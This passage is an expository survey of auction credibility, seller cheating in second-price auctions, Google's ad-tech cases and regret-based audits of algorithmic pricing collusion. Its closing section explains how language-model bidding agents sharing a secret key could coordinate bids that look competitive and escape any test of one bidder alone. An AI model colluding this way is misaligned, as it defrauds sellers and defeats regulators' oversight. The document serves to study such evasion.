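Lee and Kim also raise the possibility of a "Goldfinger attack", in which the attacker profits by weakening the currency it attacks. The threat of a price fall would not deter such an attacker.

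## An auctioneer who deals with each bidder in private

Most auctions leave no public record like the ones that exposed F2Pool and Qubic. Buyers at the large auction houses often bid by telephone, online or with a signal that the rest of the room misses, and advertising exchanges take bids from computers that never contact each other. An auctioneer who is the only link between the bidders can tell each of them something different about the others.

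Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, work out when such an auctioneer gains by cheating. In their model, the auctioneer contacts the bidders privately, one at a time. Each bidder knows only their own exchange with the auctioneer, whether they won, and what they paid. A deviation from the announced rules is safe if what each bidder sees, taken alone, could always have come from an honest auction. An auction is credible if no safe deviation earns the auctioneer more on average than following the rules.

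### A bid that nobody made

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the bids are 10 and 5. An honest seller collects 5. A dishonest seller tells the winner that the other bid was 9, and collects 9. The winner can't detect the lie, because an honest seller would also have charged 9 if the rival had bid 9. The loser bid 5 and lost, as in the honest auction. The seller could collect 10 by claiming a tie. If the two bidders told each other their bids, they would discover the lie at once.

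Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted doing this to an elderly customer who mailed in high bids. The auctioneer charged the man his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower.

A broker can also lie before anyone has agreed to a price. Akbarpour and Li describe a broker who passes a seller's asking price to a buyer and takes a 10% commission. If the seller asks for 100, the broker can quote 120 and, if the buyer accepts, keep the extra 20 on top of the commission. The seller still gets the price they asked for, and the buyer pays the price they agreed to.

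A safe deviation has to meet a weaker standard than Bahrani and Weinberg's undetectable miner. Each bidder's experience must be possible under honest play, but it need not be equally likely. A bidder who takes part often can use this difference to detect cheating. Suppose the highest rival bid is spread evenly between 0 and 100. A bid of 80 should then win at a price of 40 or less in 40% of auctions, and a bid of 40 should win in 40% of auctions, because both happen exactly when the highest rival bid is below 40. The two rates should match however the rivals bid, so the bidder can compare them without knowing how the rivals bid. If the seller always charges winners their full bid, a bid of 80 never wins at 40 or less, while a bid of 40 wins as often as before. To pass this test, the seller would have to let the invented bid win whenever it was the highest, and the object would then go unsold.

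The test needs many similar auctions and steady competition. Akbarpour and Li think advertisers could plausibly detect foul play from such statistics because advertising auctions repeat so often. But a government may sell a particular band of radio spectrum only once.

### Formats that leave the seller nothing to gain

In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid. The winner would notice any other charge, so the most the seller can safely collect is the highest bid, which the rules already prescribe. The drawback is that bidders have to guess what their rivals will bid, because bidding their full value would leave them no profit.

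In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. The seller could pretend that a rival is still bidding. Akbarpour and Li note that Christie's and Sotheby's may legally make these fake bids, known as chandelier bids. But unlike a second-price seller, who has already read the winner's bid, this seller doesn't know how high the last bidder would go.

Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the object is worth nothing to the seller. The best reserve price, below which the seller refuses to sell, is then 50. Say one bidder drops out at 60. The other's value could be anything from 60 to 100, and the seller is guaranteed a sale at 60. If the seller uses chandelier bids to push the price to 70, the remaining bidder has only a 75% chance of staying in, so the seller's expected revenue falls to 52.5. Any other increase also loses money on average.

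An ascending auction is credible only if its reserve is already the best one for the seller. If the seller had set no reserve and the first bidder dropped out at 20, pushing the price to 50 would succeed 62.5% of the time and bring in 31 on average, more than the 20 from selling at that point.

The general proof starts from the fact that in an ascending auction, each bidder should stay in until the price reaches their value, whatever the seller does with the others. If the seller had a profitable safe deviation, they could announce it openly as the rules of a new auction, and the bidders would behave in the same way. The new auction would then earn more than the original. This contradicts the assumption that the original earns the most of any auction, so no such deviation exists.

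Akbarpour and Li combine these results into a trilemma. An auction is static if each bidder is asked for a decision only once. It is strategy-proof if bidding one's true value is best whatever the others do. No revenue-maximising auction is static, strategy-proof and credible all at once, and each pair of these properties identifies one familiar format.

| Format | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
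|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |

The theorem assumes that bidders' values are independent and come from the same well-behaved distribution, that only the winner pays, and that the auctioneer wants revenue. The uniqueness of the ascending auction also requires some technical conditions. If losers may pay too, other static auctions become credible, including one in which everybody pays their bid. The first-price auction also depends on the bidders knowing the correct reserve price.

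### A seller with a secret cost

A seller's best reserve price depends on what the object is worth to them. If bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best reserve is 50 for a seller who has no use for the object and 70 for one who could get 40 for it elsewhere. Bidders usually don't know what the object is worth to the seller. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that a seller can exploit this ignorance even in a first-price auction.

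In their example, scaled up here to euros, each of two bidders values the object at €1,000 or €2,000 with equal probability, and the seller's cost is either 0 or €700. A seller with no cost should set a reserve of €1,000. Low-value bidders then bid €1,000, and high-value bidders bid €1,667. A seller with a cost of €700 should set a reserve of €2,000, which only high-value bidders will meet. Now suppose the seller has no cost.

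1. The seller tells the first bidder, truthfully, that the reserve is €1,000.
2. The first bidder bids €1,667. An honest seller would now quote the same reserve to the second bidder, and would earn €1,667 whatever the second bidder did.
3. The seller instead tells the second bidder that the reserve is €2,000, as if the cost were €700.
4. If the second bidder accepts, the seller collects €2,000. If not, the seller goes back to the first bid and collects €1,667.

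The seller earns €1,833 on average. The second bidder has received an ordinary offer from a seller with a high cost. If the first bidder loses, the explanation is that the other bidder also bid €1,667 and won the tie.

With only two possible values, the seller could avoid the problem at no cost by always setting a reserve of €2,000. When values and costs can lie anywhere in a range, no fixed reserve does as well. Banchio and colleagues prove that the seller in an optimal first-price auction then has a profitable safe deviation with probability 1. If an earlier bid beats the reserve, the seller raises the last bidder's reserve to match that bid. If no earlier bid has met the reserve, the seller lowers it slightly for the last bidder, who bids as though all the rivals were still competing.

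Banchio and colleagues also prove that no other static auction can be both credible and optimal for a seller with a secret cost. If the auction treats bidders alike and charges only the winner, the seller can credibly use the cost only to refuse a sale when the best bid is below it. The permitted bids cannot depend on the cost.

These deviations work only on bidders who don't expect them. A first bidder who realises that the seller will use their bid as a reserve for somebody else will bid less, and the seller then earns less than they could have by committing to honesty. Lin and Liu's car dealer has the same problem with buyers who see through the certificates.

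The ascending auction remains credible. Suppose the first bidder is still in at €1,500. The seller has no reason to demand €2,000 from the second bidder, because the seller does better by following the usual procedure of asking whether the second bidder will beat €1,500 and then letting the two compete. In a first-price auction, by contrast, the seller can't return to the first bidder for a higher bid.

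### Announcements, fake bidders and deposits

A seller who announces the reserve publicly before contacting anyone cannot quote different reserves to different bidders. Banchio and colleagues point out that announcing a deadline can also be enough. If the seller accepts bids only at noon on Sunday and has already told everyone the reserve, no early bid can influence what the seller tells a later bidder.

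But a seller who announces the reserve publicly could still have made a private deal beforehand. In the same example, a seller with no cost could approach the first bidder and offer to announce a reserve of €2,000, then sell to that bidder privately at €1,480 if the second bidder doesn't meet the reserve. A first bidder with the high value expects to gain €260 from this deal, compared with at most €250 in the honest auction. The seller earns €1,740 on average instead of €1,667. The second bidder faces a higher reserve and never learns about the offer. Banchio and colleagues show that the ascending auction also resists side deals of this kind.

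For a second-price auction, the seller would have to publish all the bids and the bidders' identities afterwards, as American and Canadian regulators do for spectrum auctions. Publishing them works only if the seller can't invent bidders, and many sellers have reasons to avoid it. A telecoms company may not want competitors to know what a frequency is worth to it, and published bids make it easier for colluding bidders to check that everyone has kept to their agreement.

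Cryptography can enforce honesty with less disclosure. Like a sealed envelope, a commitment hides a bid and prevents the bidder from changing it later. Bidders send the seller commitments with a deposit, the seller forwards all the commitments to everyone, and the bidders then open them. The seller can still submit commitments under false names. A false bid that the seller always opens is no worse than a reserve chosen in advance, and it gains nothing if the reserve is already optimal. The seller profits by choosing which false bids to open. With real bids of 10 and 5, a seller who had planted bids of 9 and 12 would open the 9 and pretend that the bidder behind the 12 had disappeared. This raises the price from 5 to 9, so the seller would not do it if leaving the 12 unopened meant losing a deposit of more than 4 to somebody else.

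Weinberg, one of the two computer scientists behind the undetectable Bitcoin miner, and Matheus Ferreira proposed an auction of this type in 2020. If a few bidders might value the object far more than the rest, the seller's possible gain is very large, which makes the deposit hard to set. The seller could also show different commitments to different bidders, which a public bulletin board would prevent. Akbarpour and Li add that bidders need a reliable way to exchange cryptographic keys and must be persuaded that the system works as promised. They suggest that a credible format may be cheaper.

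Other formats make fake bids useless without any cryptography. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until somebody accepts it, so if a shill (a bidder who secretly works for the seller) accepts, the seller simply keeps the object. According to Banchio and colleagues, Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden (2024) found that the Dutch auction is the only optimal auction that is "strongly shill-proof".

That doesn't protect bidders from a false reserve. Suppose a seller with a cost of €700 runs a Dutch auction with many bidders, and all but one have declined at the correct reserve of €2,000. If the seller keeps to that reserve, the last bidder accepts half the time, for an average profit of €650. Suppose the seller instead pretends to have no cost and lowers the reserve to €1,000. If the last bidder has the high value, they still accept at €1,800 or more because they fear losing to rivals who have already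 declined. If they have the low value, they pay €1,000. The average profit is then at least €700.

### How many bidders have to compare notes

If bidders can talk to each other after the auction, the seller has to deceive them as a group. Akbarpour and Li prove that more communication between bidders never makes it easier for the seller to cheat. But a second-price auction becomes credible only when every bidder joins the conversation, because the seller can attribute an invented bid to anyone who stays silent.

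Grigoryan and Möller (2024), in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, measure this by the number of participants who must, in the worst case, pool what they saw to prove that a deviation took place. Their measure covers mistakes and favouritism as well as deviations that make money for the organiser.

The index for a first-price auction is 2. If the seller gives the object to someone other than the highest bidder, the winner and anyone who bid more can prove it together. For a second-price auction with N bidders, the index is N. If the seller charges the winner a price between the two highest bids, no group of fewer than N bidders can rule out that someone outside the group bid that price.

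Suppose an auditor inspects a random half of 100 bidders. In a first-price auction, the auditor has about a 25% chance of including the two people who can prove a given deviation. In a second-price auction, even an audit of 99 bidders could fail to prove an overcharge, because the last one might have bid 9. Repeated audits would make that explanation hard to believe, because in an honest auction a randomly chosen missing bidder would have made the second-highest bid only one time in 100. If the price matches none of the 99 known bids in several auctions in a row, the auditor has strong statistical evidence of cheating, though still no proof in Grigoryan and Möller's sense.

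The same contrast appears in school admissions. Many American cities have replaced Immediate Acceptance, which has an index of 2, with Deferred Acceptance, which has an index of N. Deferred Acceptance is strategy-proof, so parents can list schools in order of preference. This makes it easier to take part in than the old system, but it is harder to check. Errors and favouritism happen. In Chicago, nearly 6,900 of more than 18,200 elementary admissions failed an audit for the 2016–2017 school year.

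### What sellers do when they can overcharge

The theory predicts that a seller who can safely overcharge will take as much as possible, and that bidders will expect this. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (Dianat and Freer, 2023) tested both predictions in a laboratory. Participants played ten rounds in groups of one seller and two buyers. The groups changed anonymously after every round, so sellers had no reputation to protect. Each buyer received a random value between 0 and 100 tokens, with 20 tokens worth £1.

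The main experiment had 285 participants, and each took part in one of three auctions. In the first-price auction and one of the two second-price auctions, the sellers could only watch while the experimenters applied the rules. In the other second-price auction, the seller saw both bids and could sell to either buyer at any price up to that buyer's bid. If buyers expected sellers to charge the full bid, they should have bid half their value, as they would in a first-price auction.

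| Auction | Predicted bid (share of value) | Actual bid (share of value) | Average revenue (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 50% | 74% | 50 |
| Second-price, seller sets the price | 50% | 83% | 53 |
| Second-price, rules enforced | 100% | 101% | 36 |

Of the 48 sellers who could overcharge, 23 always did, 22 sometimes did and three never did. On average they took 60% of the gap between the two bids, and only six took all of it in every round. They were more likely to overcharge when the gap was larger.

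In theory, all three auctions should have earned 33 tokens, because buyers who expect to be overcharged bid less. The buyers did reduce their bids, but not by enough, so sellers who could set the price earned 17 tokens more per round than those bound by the rules.

Dianat and Freer suspected that many sellers held back because they disliked breaking a rule. They recruited 72 more people for a version whose instructions described what the seller could do without mentioning the second-price rule. Those sellers took 27 percentage points more of the gap, and buyers lowered their bids to 75% of their value. The announced rule therefore restrained sellers even though nobody enforced it.

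In a separate task, 43 of the 48 original sellers truthfully reported a number they had seen on a screen, although reporting a higher number would have paid more. The experimenters could check these reports, which they can't do when a participant rolls a die in private. The truthful sellers' share of the gap was about 33 percentage points lower than that of the five who lied. Most of the truthful sellers still overcharged, so honesty in this task was a poor predictor of honesty in the auction.

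Unlike victims of a real fraud, buyers in the experiment knew from the instructions that the seller could choose the price and so could overcharge them. Buyers who trust the announced rules would presumably bid more and lose more.

### Google's advertising auctions

When somebody opens a web page, an exchange may auction the advertising space in milliseconds. The advertiser knows what it paid and the publisher knows what it received, but neither sees the whole transaction. In 2017 the trade publication Digiday, which Akbarpour and Li quote, alleged that some exchanges raised their minimum prices after the bids had arrived. With bids of 10 and 5, adding a minimum of 9 at that stage has the same effect as inventing a bid of 9.

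Google owns a large exchange, AdX, and DFP, the software that many publishers use to sell their ad space. In a suit filed in 2020, Texas and other states alleged that a secret Google programme called Bernanke charged winning advertisers the second-highest bid but sometimes paid publishers as if that bid had not existed. Google disputed the states' account. If it is accurate, Google acted like the broker who quotes one price to the buyer and another to the seller.

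The US Department of Justice and several states brought a different case against Google in a federal court in Virginia in 2023. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google was an illegal monopolist in advertising technology (Macpherson, 2026, *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*). The court found that Google had unlawfully tied AdX to DFP and used dozens of policies to disadvantage competitors and manipulate auctions in its own favour, according to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026). One of these policies, "Last Look", let AdX see the best competing price before it bid.

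Last Look gave Google an advantage like that of a seller who reads one bid before approaching the next bidder. But the findings Montoya describes are about the rules Google imposed on the market. They do not show that Google invented bids or misreported prices under rules it had promised to follow.

The government wanted Google to sell AdX and DFP, but on September 2, 2026, Judge Brinkema refused to break up the business and instead ordered changes to Google's conduct. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that she also declined to make Google publish the code for DFP's auction logic, and that the ruling set a 30-day deadline for a final judgment. The court had unsealed its full reasoning by September 20.

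Publishing the code would have let outsiders check the rules of the auction, but not whether Google ran that code on the real bids. To check that, advertisers and publishers would have to compare their records of the same auctions.

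## Pricing algorithms that pass a test for competitive conduct

The auctioneers who overcharged their bidders broke rules they had announced. Shops and landlords make no such promises about how they set prices. If their pricing software settles on high prices, customers pay more, even though the sellers may never have broken a rule or spoken to one another.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

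American antitrust law does not forbid high prices as such. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, explain that courts now require evidence of an express agreement, meaning that the sellers communicated. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court said that tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high because each recognises that they all benefit, is "not in itself unlawful". Courts can infer a conspiracy from circumstantial evidence, but only if that evidence tends to rule out independent decisions.

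One reason is that courts don't know what they could order firms to do instead. Judge Stephen Breyer wrote in 1988 that such pricing was undesirable but almost impossible to remedy, and asked how a court could make a firm set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions.

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes simulations by Calvano and colleagues of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. When the algorithm could remember the previous round, it learned to keep prices high by punishing price cuts. Nobody had programmed it to do so, and a regulator who read its source code would find no evidence of an intention to collude. Other researchers doubt that these simulations show a systematic tendency toward collusion. But Assad and colleagues found that prices at German petrol stations rose substantially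 in two-seller markets after both sellers switched to algorithmic pricing.

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose testing sellers' conduct instead of looking for an agreement between them. A seller passes if its own records show that it responded to the market about as profitably as it could. This is competitive behaviour, whatever its rivals do. A seller that keeps its price above the most profitable response gives up profit, which makes sense if doing so keeps its rivals' prices high too.

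### Two ways to measure regret

Regret is the extra profit a seller could have made by pricing differently. Let c be the seller's cost per unit, pₜ its price in round t, and Dₜ(p) the amount it would have sold in that round at price p, given what its rivals actually charged. Its profit at price p would have been uₜ(p) = (p − c)Dₜ(p).

Best-in-hindsight regret compares the seller's profit over T rounds with what the best single price q would have earned:

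max over q of (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(q) − uₜ(pₜ)]

Calibrated regret, also known as swap regret, allows a different replacement for each price the seller used. A rule σ might replace every 100 with 80 but leave every 60 alone:

max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

A hypothetical hotel charges €60 on quiet nights and €100 on busy ones. Half the nights are busy, and filling a room costs nothing. The table shows the profit at each price.

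| Price | Quiet night | Busy night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| €60 | €3,000 | €6,000 | €4,500 |
| €80 | €2,400 | €7,200 | €4,800 |
| €100 | €2,000 | €7,000 | €4,500 |

The hotel earns €3,000 on quiet nights and €7,000 on busy ones, or €5,000 on average. No single price would have averaged more than €4,800 a night, so its best-in-hindsight regret is −€200 a night. But if it had charged €80 on the nights it charged €100, it would have earned €200 more on half the nights, so its calibrated regret is €100 a night.

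A seller's private knowledge can hide collusion from the weaker measure in the same way. In an example by Hartline and colleagues, two sellers compete for customers who value each product at anything from 0 to 1. One seller has a cost of 0.1 and can recognise customers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, which is also its rival's price. This earns about 0.178 per customer, slightly more than the 0.177 it could earn from the best single price. Charging everyone else 0.60 would raise its profit to about 0.191, but would also take customers from the rival.

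Sellers can pass the audit even if their prices move together. All the hotels in a business district know that demand is higher during the week, and no sensible rule would forbid them from raising their prices on the same days. If every seller's calibrated regret approaches zero as the rounds go by, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which prices may be correlated but no seller can gain by replacing any of its prices with another.

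### High prices that nobody regrets in hindsight

Sellers can get around the weaker measure even without private knowledge. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs a market with two sellers, A and B, who have no costs and can charge 1, 2 or 3. Each cell gives A's profit and then B's, leaving out tiny adjustments that break ties.

| | B charges 1 | B charges 2 | B charges 3 |
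|---|---|---|---|
| A charges 1 | 0.615, 0.385 | 0.85, 0.30 | 0.87, 0.385 |
| A charges 2 | 0.77, 0.615 | 1.23, 0.77 | 1.70, 0.45 |
| A charges 3 | 0.615, 0.795 | 1.155, 1.23 | 1.845, 1.155 |

In the most profitable correlated equilibrium, both charge 2, so A earns 1.23 and B earns 0.77. Suppose B uses a common kind of learning algorithm, which nearly always picks the price that would have earned the most so far. A charges 1 for a million rounds and then 3 for 1.1 million.

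While A charges 1, B earns the most by also charging 1. Charging 3 would have earned almost as much, while charging 2 would have earned 0.085 less per round. After A switches to 3, a price of 3 soon looks best in B's records. B would now earn more by charging 2, but the total earnings recorded for 2 start 85,000 behind and gain on those for 3 by only 0.075 per round. Catching up would take more than 1.1 million rounds, and A stops before then.

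Over the whole period, A averages about 1.26 per round and B about 0.79, so both earn more than in any correlated equilibrium. Neither has any best-in-hindsight regret, because the best single price for each was 3, which would have earned the same total. An audit based on that measure would have passed them both. But both have calibrated regret, which is a stricter measure. A would have made about 0.074 more profit per round by charging 2 in the rounds when it charged 1, and B about 0.039 more by charging 2 in the rounds when it charged 3.

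### What the audit needs and what passing means

For each round, the seller gives the auditor the price it posted, the amount it sold, and the probability its algorithm assigned to each possible price. The auditor doesn't need the source code or any data from rivals.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows what the seller would have sold at the prices it did not post in a given round. The auditor estimates this from the rounds in which the algorithm did post them. If the algorithm posts a price 10% of the time and sells 0.4 units each time, the auditor enters 0.4/0.1 = 4 units for that price in those rounds and zero in the others. The average across all rounds is then 0.4, which is correct.

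The auditor then finds the best replacement for each price and adds up the gains to estimate the seller's regret. Because the seller's true cost is unknown, the auditor repeats the calculation for every cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest estimate. The auditor adds a margin for statistical error and passes the seller if the result is at most 2r, where r is the target level of regret. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most r will very probably pass, and a seller whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost will very probably fail.

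Hartline and colleagues call a seller who passes the audit "plausibly non-collusive", meaning that its prices would be close to the best available given some cost in the allowed range and some private information. Failing doesn't prove collusion, since a seller who is bad at setting prices fails too. They consider this acceptable because known algorithms can achieve vanishing calibrated regret whatever the rivals do, so any seller can choose to comply. Sellers with too few records also fail. The seller therefore has to supply evidence in its own favour, unlike an athlete in a doping case, where the anti-doping authority has to find the evidence.

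The original audit works only if the algorithm tries every price from time to time. The 2025 refinement drops this requirement and makes the least favourable assumption about prices the seller never tried. Demand can't rise when the price does, so the auditor assumes the seller would have sold as much at an untested price as at the nearest lower price it did test. Suppose a seller with a cost of 1 sells 0.3 units at a price of 4 and never tries 5. The auditor assumes it would also have sold 0.3 units at 5, for a profit of 1.2 instead of 0.9, and counts the difference as regret. The seller can clear itself by occasionally charging 5 and showing that sales fall. Hartline and colleagues prove that any audit that reliably catches high regret must be at least this strict. They also show that if an algorithm changes its behaviour slowly, the auditor can estimate its probabilities from the prices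 it posted.

The audit is based only on what the algorithm did. If a seller secretly tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one, and it lands on the competitive one, the seller passes. An auditor cannot tell from the records of a single run which program the seller would otherwise have used.

The amount of data required is a serious obstacle. For k possible prices, a highest price of P, a minimum probability m of trying each price, and an error rate of α, a sufficient number of rounds is

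2 ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/m + 1)²

With ten prices up to 1, a target regret of 0.01, a minimum probability of 1% and an error rate of 5%, this comes to about 170 billion rounds, which would take more than 5,000 years at one round per second. A sharper analysis might reduce the number, but the current pass rule uses the same cautious margin of error, so sellers with much less data could not pass. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using the audit in online markets with very frequent sales.

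### Appearing to have higher costs

Even with unlimited data, the test would have another gap. Suppose a seller with unit cost c can sell 10 − p units at price p, given the rival's current price. Its profit is (p − c)(10 − p), which is highest at p = (10 + c)/2. If its true cost is 2, the best price is 6 and the profit is 16. At a price of 7, it earns 15, so its regret is 1.

But 7 is the best price for a seller with a cost of 4, so the seller's regret is zero if the auditor must allow for that cost. If the auditor could rule out any cost above 3, the seller's lowest possible regret would be 0.25. At a cost of 3, the best price is 6.50, which earns 12.25, while 7 earns 12. In this market, each extra euro of cost that the auditor must allow for lets the seller charge 50 cents more without regret.

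The seller gives up 1 per round by charging 7, but this can still be profitable if it keeps the rival from cutting its price. For example, if a price war would reduce demand to 8 − p, the seller could earn at most 9 instead of the 15 it earns now. More records wouldn't expose a seller who always prices as though its cost were 4. The auditor would need invoices or some other evidence of the true cost.

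An algorithm can produce this pattern even if its owner has entered the true cost. Hartline and colleagues ran 100 simulations, each with a million rounds, of two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, whose customers valued each product at anything from 0 to 1. Both sellers used a version of Q-learning that kept one score for each price and had no memory of the rival's behaviour, so neither could learn to punish the other's price cuts. The algorithm assumes a stable market, but here the rival was learning too, and the resulting errors in the scores led to high prices.

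| | Seller with cost 0.1 | Seller with cost 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price in the most profitable equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Usual price under Q-learning | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Profit in the most profitable equilibrium | 0.159 | 0.114 |
| Usual profit under Q-learning | 0.169 | 0.122 |

The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1 and about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, an auditor who knew the true cost would flag the seller, but one who had to allow for costs up to 0.3 would not. This comparison leaves out the margin for error. With the formal rule's margin at a 5% error rate, no seller could pass after only a million rounds, because these algorithms try most prices so rarely.

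American law can treat such cases under a per se rule, which bans a practice regardless of its effects in each case, or under the rule of reason, which requires a court to examine the circumstances. Hartline and colleagues would make passing the audit a per se requirement and use the rule of reason to decide which costs are plausible in a particular industry. They add that regulators could require suppliers of pricing software to log the costs sellers enter. These logs would help with the Q-learning sellers, but not with a seller who enters a false cost.

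*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes another gap, in which sellers hide coordination in the joint distribution of their prices without raising their regret.

### High prices without threats

Economists often attribute tacit collusion to threats, with each seller keeping its price high because the other would punish a cut. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that high prices can arise even when one seller uses a no-regret learning algorithm and the other ignores its rival's prices.

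In the basic model, two sellers with no costs choose prices between 0 and 1, and every customer buys from the cheaper one. Ordinary competition pushes prices almost to zero, while a monopolist would charge 1. If one seller picks a price uniformly at random in every round, the other can learn which price earns it the most. At a price of q, the learner wins a customer with probability 1 − q and earns q(1 − q) on average, so it learns to charge 0.50. The random seller then wins half the customers at an average price of 0.25. Averaged over all customers, the learner earns 0.25 and the random seller 0.125, so the average customer pays 0.375.

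The random seller can do better by choosing high prices more often. If its price is at least q with probability 0.37/q, for every q between 0.37 and 1, the learner earns 0.37 at any price in that range. A slight adjustment makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The random seller then undercuts the learner 63% of the time and also earns about 0.37 per customer. Together they collect about 0.74 (exactly 2/e), nearly three-quarters of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found this result numerically for up to 200 price levels, although their proofs guarantee only a smaller fraction.

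If the learner has vanishing calibrated regret, neither seller can gain noticeably by switching to any other algorithm. The learner already makes the best reply to a fixed pattern of prices. The random seller would earn almost nothing extra from an algorithm that reacts or makes threats. High prices are therefore an equilibrium, even though the random seller would never retaliate if the learner cut its price.

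This depends on the sellers using different kinds of algorithm. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if both sellers use one of the common learning algorithms, prices in the basic model fall to the competitive level. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) finds that collusion that sustains high prices is also fragile when participants defect.

### Exploitation, or lawful conduct with a bad outcome

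The learner would pass an audit of calibrated regret, but the random seller would fail. Since the learner charges almost 1, the random seller could have earned almost 1 per customer by charging slightly less every time. It earned 0.37, so its regret is about 0.63. But it could not have kept the extra profit for long, because the learner would have cut its own price in response. Both measures of regret ignore such reactions because they hold the rival's past prices fixed.

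Researchers disagree about whether the random seller has done anything wrong. Calvano and colleagues reserve the word "collusion" for schemes that reward high prices and punish low ones, and attribute other high prices to a failure to optimise. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues reply that in their equilibrium no seller makes threats or fails to optimise. They also deny that the random seller exploits the learner, since the learner profits too, and describe it as "implicitly cooperating" with the learner. They suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to expand.

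Hartline and colleagues answer in the 2025 refinement that a regulator can exclude this outcome without deciding what caused it. If two sellers keep prices above the competitive level, they cannot both have vanishing calibrated regret, so at least one will fail if the regulator audits both. Hartline leaves open whether a seller who deliberately leads with a high price is colluding. Such a seller looks just like one who charges too much out of ignorance, and both count as uncompetitive under the audit.

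The disagreement matters because failing the random seller comes close to ordering it to set prices as though its rival would never react, and Breyer thought courts could not enforce such an order. Algorithms that price this way exist, so the seller could comply, but it would have to give up a profitable strategy that involves no agreement and no threat. A ban on threats alone would not cover that strategy, and if an investigator forced the learner to cut its price, the random seller would not retaliate.

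### RealPage and the bans on rent-setting software

In the best-known American case, the Department of Justice sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, in August 2024. The department alleged that landlords used the software to share confidential information and align their rents. This alleged conduct is closer to ordinary communication between competitors than to the use of algorithms that learn separately.

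In November 2025, the US Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage. The company would stop using competitors' non-public data when calculating rents, and would train its models on such data only if it was at least 12 months old. These terms address information sharing, but don't require the resulting rents to pass any test of competitiveness.

San Francisco banned automated rent-setting in 2024. Hartline and colleagues read this as a ban on all algorithmic pricing of rental housing, and object that it would also exclude software that makes the market more competitive. California and New York passed laws on pricing algorithms in 2025. California's law covers pricing tools that two or more businesses use and that draw on competitors' data. New York's prohibits landlords from setting rents with software that gathers and analyses data from several owners. A federal bill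 was still a proposal in July 2026, according to *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026).

They argue that rules of this kind should not try to suppress all useful exchange of information between algorithms. They define sellers' behaviour as creating no valuable information if each seller could have done equally well with one fixed price. They prove that, for a broad class of learning algorithms, there are games in which sellers who minimise calibrated regret never settle into such behaviour. Each seller learns to use information in the other's changing prices, although neither has shared any data. A strict ban on implicit communication would therefore exclude some of the algorithms that the audit is designed to permit.

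That objection is weaker against a law that covers only shared tools and competitors' data. But such a law might not cover two sellers whose separate algorithms learn from their own sales, as in the Q-learning simulations. Software suppliers face more legal risk under the existing rules. Hartline and colleagues note that a supplier who coordinates sellers on an algorithm known to produce high prices already breaks the law. Suppliers could use the audit to find out which of their algorithms produce high prices before recommending any.

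## Bidding and pricing agents built on language models

An audit of calibrated regret examines one seller's records at a time, as do most tests for high prices. Companies that use language models to bid or set prices could unintentionally defeat such tests, because competitors can rent the same model. Two competitors using the same model may bid alike without ever being in contact, while each one's bids look normal. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* calculates what this can cost a seller and explains why nobody who studies the bidders separately can detect it.

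### Bids that rise and fall together

Suppose two bidders compete in a long series of first-price auctions. Each bidder's bids are spread evenly between €0 and €100, and the seller collects the higher one. If the bids are independent, both are below x with probability (x/100)², so the higher bid averages €66.67. If the bidders always submit identical bids, the seller collects an average of €50. The seller loses a quarter of the revenue, even though each bidder still bids above €80 in a fifth of the auctions.

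The higher of two bids a and b can be written as

(a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

The average of the first part depends only on the two marginal distributions. If those distributions stay fixed, coordination can lower the seller's revenue only by shrinking the gap between the bids. Taking turns to bid high, as some cartels do, would widen the gap here and raise revenue. If one bidder bids b and the other bids 100 − b, the gap averages €50 and the seller's revenue averages €75.

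The bidders don't have to exchange messages before each auction. They can share a secret key once and use it to turn each auction's public details into the same random-looking number z. Each bidder then mixes z with a private random number e:

√ρ z + √(1 − ρ) e

If z and e both follow the standard normal distribution, so does their mixture, for any ρ between 0 and 1. The bidder converts this mixture into a bid with exactly the same distribution as an honest bidder's. The bids are independent at ρ = 0 and always rise and fall together at ρ = 1. In the full model, the bidders coordinate only the part of each bid that public information can't explain.

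Because z is new in every auction, the unexplained parts of one bidder's bids are independent draws from the honest distribution, as they would be under competition. Any test that uses only those bids and the public facts about each auction therefore has data with the same distribution in both cases, so its power equals its false-positive rate, however many auctions it covers.

The dice player who reported a single roll to two clerks used the same trick. But if z carried over partly from one auction to the next, each bidder's own bids would become correlated over time, and a test of one bidder could detect that. The proof also doesn't cover a record of which bids won, since winning depends on the other bids.

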